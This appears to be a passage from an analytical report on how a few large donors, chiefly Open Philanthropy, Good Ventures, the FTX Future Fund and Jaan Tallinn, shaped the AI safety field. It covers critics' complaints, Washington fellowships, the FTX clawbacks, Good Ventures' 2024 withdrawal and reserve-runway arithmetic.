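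These replies are decent evidence that Open Philanthropy had no policy of punishing critics. They are much weaker evidence about self-censorship, because a researcher who expects punishment will keep quiet whether or not the expectation is correct. Cremer also reported that people had privately thanked her for writing what they would not dare to write. Nobody can count these people, and her account of the pressure relies on colleagues she did not name.

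Some readers blamed the hostility on the paper, which they thought covered too much and relied more on assertion than argument. One of them said funders have a responsibility to limit the spread of wrong and harmful arguments, but conceded that it is hard to tell bad criticism from unwelcome criticism when working within the view being criticized. Others objected strongly to giving funders that role.

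Rejected applicants cannot easily find out whether criticism counted against them. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy declined most opportunities it came across, that a refusal alone did not show why, and that most of the guesses he had heard about the reasons were wrong. This is plausible for any large funder, but it leaves someone like Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, who thought his public criticism had hurt his chances, with no way to check. An outside reviewer with access to the rejected applications could compare known critics with similar applicants who had not criticized the funder.

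### Who counts as an expert

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed academic study of the field's culture. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge.

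They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student club, reads *Superintelligence*, starts a career in AI and follows safety research on the community's forums. This student might never have to convince anyone outside the community. The donors' own records show similar overlaps, including the same few people judging applications for several funds.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out of their analysis, so they cannot show that AI safety was more closed than other young fields. Specialists in most subjects review one another's work, but the main donors less often belong to the same community as the researchers and reviewers.

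Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace some of this insularity to the lack of an existing field. Donors had to choose people before there were degrees or university programmes to guide them, and researchers shared their work on forums without formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

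Campos and Schiff also quote Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's 2023 charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Yet they describe persistent disputes within the field over how hard it is to make AI safe, whether AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm, and whether development should pause. People who disagree about these issues could still share habits of argument that outsiders would question.

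Berger and Oehlsen cite an essay contest as a sign of openness. The Forecasting Research Institute won it, and forecasting is one of the four practices that Ahmed and colleagues identify as typical of the community. The prize is good evidence of openness to different conclusions, but weaker evidence of openness to different methods.

Ahmed's other complaint was about disclosure. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she said she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's link to effective altruism. She also described computer science professors who accepted money from the FTX Future Fund as an ordinary grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. She did not say how common either practice was.

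The critics' own study had a similar problem, because people who shared an outlook were vouching for each other. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had collected papers on power in AI that were having trouble finding a publisher. Metcalf thought that earlier reviewers had discouraged criticism of the computing community, which may be true, but that doesn't make the contributors' reviews independent.

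### Donor-paid fellows in Washington

Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* added that people funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had asked to look into AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that staff funded this way were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

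The placements are well documented, but their effect is harder to establish. A fellow may change a senator's mind, supply arguments for what the senator already thought, or be ignored. Congress's output gives little sign of a takeover. The bipartisan bills members introduced in the second half of 2023 dealt with matters such as privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. A better test would compare offices that had a fellow with similar offices that applied but did not get one.

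Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies AI's present harms, saw a conflict of interest. She argued that Open Philanthropy was promoting a licensing system for AI that only a few companies, those in its own network, could cope with, according to *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a retelling of the Politico story in the conservative magazine The New American. Open Philanthropy did have ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, but those ties alone cannot show its motive, because someone who sincerely feared catastrophe could also favour licences.

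Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Open Philanthropy was separate from Horizon, the organization that ran the fellowship. He said that Horizon's founders had at first run the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows. His reply answers the charge of direct control but does not rule out indirect influence, since anyone who runs a programme on one donor's money has a reason to choose fellows the donor would like.

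Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, which is too strong a word for the funding itself, since Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants and outside groups had been paying for fellows in Congress for decades. But someone who met a Senate aide could easily have been unaware that a donor with strong views on AI funded the aide's salary. Naming the donor in the aide's public profile and in every policy memo would have removed much of this objection.

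Critics' figures for the spending also need checking. Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. At $100,000 per fellow, that would pay for 100 fellows a year. Politico's count of "more than a dozen" may be incomplete, or Metcalf's figure may include much more than salaries in Congress.

Politico's findings concern 2023, after the supposed trough in public attention. In 2016–2021, Open Philanthropy worked in Washington mainly through the Georgetown centre, whose analysts published under their own names and whose donor was public from the start. The charge of hidden influence is therefore weaker for those years, although some people who trained at the centre later advised the government.

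### Money and attention for present harms

In a 2022 essay in *Wired*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, argued that effective altruism's billionaires had funded a brand of "AI safety" that drew researchers towards imagined future systems and away from people whom AI was already harming. She inferred this effect on research mainly from the pattern of who had funded whom.

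Her co-author Émile Torres, who worked on AI safety before becoming a critic of the field, argued more broadly to Hendrix that the ideas behind AI safety had also inspired the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Without those ideas, Torres argued, almost nobody would be talking about artificial general intelligence. This is a reasonable account of why some founders started their companies, but it explains less about the companies' growth, which required billions of dollars from investors who, as Torres acknowledged, expected a profit.

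The donors' money probably did not displace much funding for work on AI's present harms. Open Philanthropy also funded global health and farm animal welfare, and without an AI risk programme it would more likely have spent the money on those than on algorithmic bias. Other donors did fund work on present harms. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at MIT and Harvard. The fund was nearly as large as the grant Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI that year.

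Officials and journalists have limited time, so talk of catastrophe could still have drawn their attention away from present harms without any money changing hands. In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about catastrophe, looked for signs of this in the months after catastrophe became a major news story that spring. If it was happening, interest in present harms should have fallen or grown more slowly.

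Grunewald found little sign that attention to existential risk was crowding out attention to present harms. People who campaign on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Google searches rose for 11 of the 14 people, organizations and topics he tracked. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Grunewald counted the British AI Safety Summit as some evidence of crowding out, since three of its four sessions on risks were related to existential risk.

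A rise in searches could simply reflect the growing interest in AI of every kind. Grunewald therefore used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected each search term once general interest in AI was taken into account. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a term normally vary. These are the only four whose 95% confidence intervals exclude zero:

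| Search term | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, a linguist and critic of AI | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Grunewald found that attention to present harms had not suffered, with copyright as the one possible exception. However, his table also shows a small negative effect on "AI ethics". He warned that the model was inaccurate because it left out factors that could influence both kinds of search, and he called the results weak evidence.

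He also listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three groups that work on present harms. The next table shows the total awarded each year, in millions of dollars. He listed no awards for 2022.

| Recipient | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.83 |
| AI for the People | – | – | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | – | – | 2.00 | 1.10 |
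| Total | 0.21 | 0.20 | 3.07 | 3.28 |

The totals for 2021 and 2023 are nearly equal. Spread over their terms, the 2021 awards come to about $1.3 million a year and the 2023 awards to about $1.4 million, counting the one grant without a stated term as lasting one year. So these foundations do not seem to have lost interest. But Grunewald noted that a grant can take months to arrange, and that MacArthur may have made its 2023 awards before catastrophe was in the news. In November 2023, ten American foundations also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

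Grunewald considered each strand of evidence inconclusive by itself. All of it comes from a time when attention to AI was growing quickly, so there was more attention to share. The evidence cannot show whether a computer science student in 2018 chose a fellowship on catastrophic risk over a doctorate on algorithmic bias. Such displacement is plausible, but the numbers were small, since the Open Phil AI Fellowship supported only 29 people in its first four classes.

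The donors may have affected work on present harms more directly through their views on policy. Berger and Oehlsen write that proposed rules on smaller-scale harms often seem too restrictive to them, and that they are typically sceptical of regulation that would not reduce the worst risks. Someone campaigning for such rules could fairly see an organization that gives officials this advice as an opponent, even if it takes no money away from the campaign.

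### The argument in recent disputes over regulation

Opponents of AI regulation now use the donors' role to discredit people who call for regulation. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* urges journalists to report who pays for warnings about AI, and names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune paid for much of the FTX Future Fund. The request is reasonable, and readers would benefit if journalists applied it to everyone in the debate. But the essay also dismisses the disaster scenarios as "riddled with holes" without saying what the holes are, and naming donors doesn't show that the scenarios are flawed.

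Kayser-Bril (2026), a critic who wants more regulation, blames company executives rather than philanthropists in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He argues that in 2023 they talked up the risk of extinction to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes, and that this weakened the European Union's AI Act. He attributes the statement on extinction to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a nonprofit published it and they only signed it, so the warning did not come from the industry alone.

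He also points out that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed documented harms and did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. If he is right, the donors had not yet set the public agenda on AI during the supposed trough. They had paid for people and ideas that were available when politicians became interested in 2023.

By then the donors had rich opponents. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign, led by IBM and Meta, against strict rules, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a congressman who had once said AI "freaked" him out, was now unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced systems. A critic had told Politico that the money for AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided". That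 was not true of lobbying as a whole, though it may have been true of fellowships.

In reply to the political charge, Berger and Oehlsen say they want the work to remain bipartisan. They openly favour some regulation, and list California's SB 53, a law on safety practices at large AI developers, among the proposals they find valuable. A reader of lukeprog's post doubted that the programme was bipartisan and asked whether Good Ventures was closed to policy work on the right.

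A newer version of the complaint concerns Anthropic, whose co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. Some effective altruists have asked what will happen if the company's staff become the main donors to the groups that are supposed to watch it. This would be a more serious conflict of interest than most of those in 2016–2021, because the donors' fortunes would depend on the company.

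### Reception and truth

Dependence on a few donors could make people less willing to listen to the field's sound arguments, or it could make the arguments themselves worse. The evidence for a loss of trust is much stronger. Critics on the left and the right have used the donors' names against the field, and the advice to play down links with effective altruism suggests that people in the field expected the association to hurt them.

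Errors in the field's conclusions are harder to detect because everyone who might notice them may share the same assumption. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, and a donor funds 80 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900. A survey of the donor's grantees would find that 80% are worried, compared with 10% of all researchers, but this difference would result from the donor's choices and would not be evidence of the size of the risk. The grantees might still be right, but their agreement should not make anyone more confident that they are.

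The remedies also differ. Disclosing every grant would help with trust, but a researcher who discloses a donor can still share that donor's mistaken views. Paying sceptics to look for errors would improve the research, though few people outside the field might notice. Cremer asked for both kinds of change, including whistle-blower protection, open funding decisions and money for critical work.

### Public funding or a wider membership

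A public research agency would have made the field more accountable, because it answers to elected politicians and usually asks outside scientists to judge proposals. But in 2016 few of those scientists had thought about AI catastrophe, so the least conventional groups, such as MIRI, would probably still have needed private donors. An American agency might well also have cared more about military advantage than about the risk of losing control of AI.

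Membership dues could not have replaced the donors. At $50 each, it would have taken 620,000 members to match Open Philanthropy's average of about $31 million a year, when most Americans had heard little about AI. Campos and Schiff contrast AI risk with climate change and animal welfare, which campaigners presented early on as social problems that concerned everyone. They compare AI risk, which remained a technical subject for a small elite, to nuclear safety and the early open-source internet community.

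Sharing control over the existing money would have been more realistic, because it required only the donors' consent. Open Philanthropy could have let outside panels, including critics of its approach and people from other disciplines, award a tenth of its budget, about $3 million a year. Some of that money might have gone to public campaigns or to research on slowing AI development, and some would surely have gone to weak projects. The panels would also have given researchers a second place to apply if they had offended Open Philanthropy's staff. But they would have lasted only as long as the donor kept paying for them.

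## What happened when large donors withdrew

Two large donors have withdrawn money from AI risk work since the supposed trough: the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and Good Ventures in 2024. These withdrawals are the closest thing to an experiment on how much the field depends on large donors, because neither donor said it was leaving over poor work by its grantees. Two other cases are less useful. Grantees could see the 2018 gap in the Future of Life Institute's grants coming for years, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed with money still unspent.

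### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, and made grants worth about $100 million. Nick Beckstead, who led the team and was one of the main people judging applications, had investigated CHAI's 2021 grant for Open Philanthropy.

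McAleese estimates that $32 million of the Future Fund's money went to AI safety between February and August. The table compares this with his 2022 figures for the other main funds. It includes only 60% of his $5 million figure for the Long-Term Future Fund, because about 40% of that fund's income came from Open Philanthropy.

| Donor | AI safety grants, 2022 | Share | Share without the Future Fund |
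|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | 63% | 88% |
| Future Fund, to August | $32 million | 28% | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | 6% | 8% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, other donors' money | $3 million | 3% | 4% |

For a few months the field had a second large donor. Ought got $5 million, two and a half times what it had planned to spend in 2022. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million for research on alignment theory. AI Impacts got $250,000, nearly 40% of its planned budget, for its survey of AI experts.

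Grantees had no notice. The FTX Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes a letter in which the team warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. The $32 million therefore measures what the fund had been giving, while the loss was the unpaid commitments and whatever it would have given later. At the pace of its first six months, its later giving to AI safety would have been roughly $60 million a year.

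### Claims for repayment

The bankruptcy also put at risk money that grantees had already received. A bankrupt company's estate collects what it can for creditors, who in this case were mostly FTX's customers. American law lets the estate reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before the filing. The estate can also reclaim gifts from the previous two years if the company was already insolvent, because the recipient gave nothing of equal value in return. This is called a clawback, and it can happen even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so all its grants fell within the two years.

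Some groups returned all the money they had received from FTX. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled for 100% of what it had received. Habryka, in *Habryka's quick takes*, put the American branch's share at $22.5 million and guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering it. Effective Ventures replied, confirming only that the money was already secured and that none of its projects would have to contribute. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds* that it had also returned all its FTX money.

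Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had a harder time. It had spent or committed its FTX money before the fraud came to light, and it ran out of cash in early 2023. Open Philanthropy declined to give it money for repayments. According to Lightcone's later account, quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, it returned around half of the FTX money and spent another 15% on legal fees, leaving about 35% for its work. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence.

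People with small grants were at less risk of being sued, because 25 hours of work by FTX's most expensive lawyers, at $2,000 an hour, would have cost as much as a $50,000 grant. The estate's deadline for new claims in American courts passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. The main exceptions were grantees whom the estate had already sued and those who had agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand thought the limit there might be six years. Another grantee waited until the deadline had passed before donating the whole grant to charity.

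### The response of other donors

Open Philanthropy's first response, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, was to pause most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth for about a month. It would keep its existing promises, continue with some urgent grants and consider FTX's grantees alongside everyone else. It also expected to raise its standard for new grants, since more groups now needed money and its own capital had shrunk with the stock market. The higher standard meant that groups FTX had never funded could also lose funding.

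Readers disagreed about whether this was sensible. One argued that Open Philanthropy should spend much more for a year or so. Another answered that some FTX-funded projects did not deserve to survive, and favored three-month exit grants that would help people find other work. A third suggested asking the former Future Fund team which grants it was most enthusiastic about and starting with those, because the team had already done much of the vetting.

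The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for all of 2022. Ought was among the recipients. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme, aimed to distribute another $5 million. Together these sums were more than half of what the Future Fund had given, though donors would surely have given some of the money anyway. Jaan Tallinn was the main donor behind both, so the field had largely gone back to relying on him and Good Ventures.

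Few established groups seem to have closed. Ought turned its research assistant software into a company in 2023, and AI Impacts ran another survey that year. Lightcone shut its shared office in Berkeley, which had cost about $3 million to run, according to figures in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. Lightcone was also losing some of its Open Philanthropy money by then, so FTX was not the only cause of the closure. Unpaid grants to individuals probably did more damage than these examples suggest, because people who gave up on research plans would not be counted as closures.

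The FTX case is only moderate evidence about 2016–2021. Most recipients had operated without Future Fund money until a few months earlier, so they had little time to become dependent on it. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and the interest that followed may have made replacement money easier to find than it would have been in 2018.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

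Good Ventures had funded some of its grantees for much longer. In 2024 it decided to stop funding a "handful" of sub-causes, which it said made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures reports that it funded $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, so the cut was at most about $29 million a year across all causes. If the 10% limit applied to the $73 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2022, AI safety lost less than about $7 million.

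The affected grantees heard about the withdrawal before the public did. This was gentler than FTX's collapse, but there was no public list of the sub-causes that lost support, so other donors had trouble working out where the funding gaps were.

Several of the gaps concerned AI, including research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could matter morally. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reported in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that it had probably lost significant funding for this work. It had found some replacement money but no long-term commitments. Good Ventures also ruled out almost anything involving the rationality community, the network around LessWrong, even when that was only part of a group's work. This excluded Lightcone altogether. Open Philanthropy had started cutting back there a year earlier. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure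 General Support (2023)* records $2,590,000 over two years for LessWrong and new projects, but only a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. According to Lightcone, most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

Dustin Moskovitz gave his reasons in the comments on *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, Alexander Berger's announcement of the decision. He wrote that each new area took attention, energy and political influence as well as money, and that he felt responsible for whatever his grants led to. He said he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He also wrote of the rationality community, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it did good on balance.

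Habryka objected that this amounted to blacklisting people for their methods, associations or conclusions. He thought AI risk was too complicated for a donor to decide in advance which conclusions researchers could reach. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to make narrower cuts but failed, because he could not tell when making a grant whether he would regret it. He had not meant to discourage people from working on unusual questions, but he accepted Habryka's report that he had. This is better evidence of a chilling effect than most earlier complaints about Open Philanthropy, because the donor himself conceded it.

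A commenter proposed that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent fund, which could then support strange projects without implicating Good Ventures. Moskovitz had once suggested the same thing, but his team had told him that critics would still hold him responsible. For example, he said people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney he had not voted for. His only connection to the man was a 2019 grant to a group that backed him years later. Habryka agreed that a fund would not protect Moskovitz's reputation but still favoured one because it would have given the field a second decision-maker.

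Donations from individuals kept Lightcone Infrastructure going. During 2023 it cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million, and Pollock quotes it thanking Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each. In 2025 it raised about $3.1 million, almost exactly its spending net of rental income. For 2026 it needed about $2 million and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million. Tallinn, that fund's main donor, had also lent Lightcone the money to buy its conference site, so losing one large donor left it more dependent on another.

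Good Ventures partly reversed the decision in October 2025, too late to help any group that had closed in the meantime. It became open to funding work on digital minds and to considering, case by case, a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy and macrostrategy (research on the big questions about humanity's future).

### How long reserves last

Suppose an organization spends $100,000 a month and takes in the same amount, $60,000 of it from one donor. It has nine months of reserves, or $900,000. When the donor leaves, the other $40,000 a month keeps coming in, so the organization loses $60,000 a month and lasts 15 months. If it immediately cuts spending by a third, to about $66,700, it loses only $26,700 a month and lasts almost 34 months.

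The next table adds two complications. In one, half of the other donors' money also stops, perhaps because they take the withdrawal as a bad sign. In the other, the organization has to repay the last year of the large donor's grants, or $720,000.

| What happens | No cuts | Spending cut by a third |
|---|---|---|
| Only the large donor leaves | 15 months | 34 months |
| Half of the other income also stops | 11 months | 19 months |
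| The large donor leaves and the organization repays a year of its grants | 3 months | 7 months |

Repayment is by far the worst of these because it uses up the reserves that were supposed to give the organization time. Cutting quickly also matters a lot. If the organization waits six months before cutting, it has $540,000 left and lasts about 26 months in total instead of 34. Even after the cut, it loses money. Without a new donor, it would have to shrink by 60% to survive indefinitely.

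### The MacArthur Foundation and nuclear security

Nuclear security lost a larger share of its private funding than AI risk work lost in 2024. The MacArthur Foundation, which had helped pay for the task force behind the Nunn-Lugar Act, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Commonly quoted estimates say it had supplied between a third and a half of the field's private funding, depending on the year. Think tanks and university centres were the most exposed to the loss, and some relied on the foundation for much of their nuclear work.

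MacArthur had commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy ORS Impact. The foundation's main goal was to reduce the world's stocks of material usable in nuclear weapons. The evaluators found some useful work by grantees but no clear path from it to that goal. MacArthur made final grants to support its grantees until about the end of 2023, which gave them roughly two years' notice.

Private funding for the field then fell from nearly $50 million a year to a little over $30 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors close to effective altruism, started a much smaller fund for nuclear weapons policy. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put nuclear war back in the news, but no donor of MacArthur's size replaced it, which suggests that renewed public attention does not bring the money back by itself.

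Like nuclear risk work, AI risk work aims to prevent a catastrophe, a goal with no clear measure of progress. Even a patient donor can read years of respectable reports and reasonably conclude that the work is leading nowhere. Open Philanthropy could have reached that conclusion about AI risk in 2019. The consequences might have been worse than in the nuclear field, because AI risk groups were younger and governments employed hardly anyone to do similar work, while nuclear experts could look for jobs in government laboratories and arms control agencies. On the other hand, AI researchers could more easily find well-paid work at companies, and some people who were getting rich from technology admired the field.

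### Donor concentration since 2022

In his 2024 post, Open Philanthropy's Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described a major change of direction, in which Open Philanthropy would work more with other donors as Good Ventures approached its intended level of spending. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since hired a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists.

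Reducing grantees' reliance on Open Philanthropy has proved awkward. In 2023 EA Funds announced a plan to end the Long-Term Future Fund's and a sister fund's reliance on it. Open Philanthropy would match other donations at 2:1, up to $3.5 million for each fund. If that meant two dollars from Open Philanthropy for every dollar from someone else, it would still have supplied two-thirds of the money raised through the match.

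Coefficient Giving is still central to the field. Berger and Oehlsen mention a single $40 million call for technical safety research, more than Open Philanthropy awarded for all AI risk work in an average year before 2022. MATS describes itself as the largest AI safety research fellowship and supports 100 fellows twice a year. It wrote in *What would your organisation do with extra funding* that it was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", although it wanted more money to expand.

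Governments have become an alternative source of funding for some researchers. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million programme for alignment research, about half the size of the $40 million call. The programme gives technical researchers somewhere else to apply, but it does little for groups that criticize government policy or run forums.

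New private donors add less independence if they all take the same advice. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* says that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated this macrostrategy group and are recommending it to people in their networks. This protects Forethought if one donor loses interest, but a group that failed to convince the same two advisers would have trouble reaching those donors. In 2024 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would consider funding the areas Good Ventures had abandoned if another donor wanted to pay. Habryka was sceptical because he expected Open Philanthropy's staff to find it hard to ignore Moskovitz's preferences. He thought a separate organization would better serve a new donor with more than about $200 million.

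Moskovitz and Habryka also disagreed about what attracts new donors. Moskovitz believed the movement's fringe was putting them off, while Habryka thought work on strange questions had drawn in Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. Their gifts to MIRI and Lightcone fit Habryka's view, but grant lists would not show the donors Moskovitz had in mind, because they never gave.

Technical researchers depend less on a few large donors than they did in 2016–2021, now that they can also apply to governments, companies and more private donors. Groups without a product, a university or a government sponsor still rely mainly on Moskovitz, Tallinn and a few other rich individuals. Lightcone's experience suggests that a group that loses Moskovitz's funding has to shrink considerably to survive on the rest.
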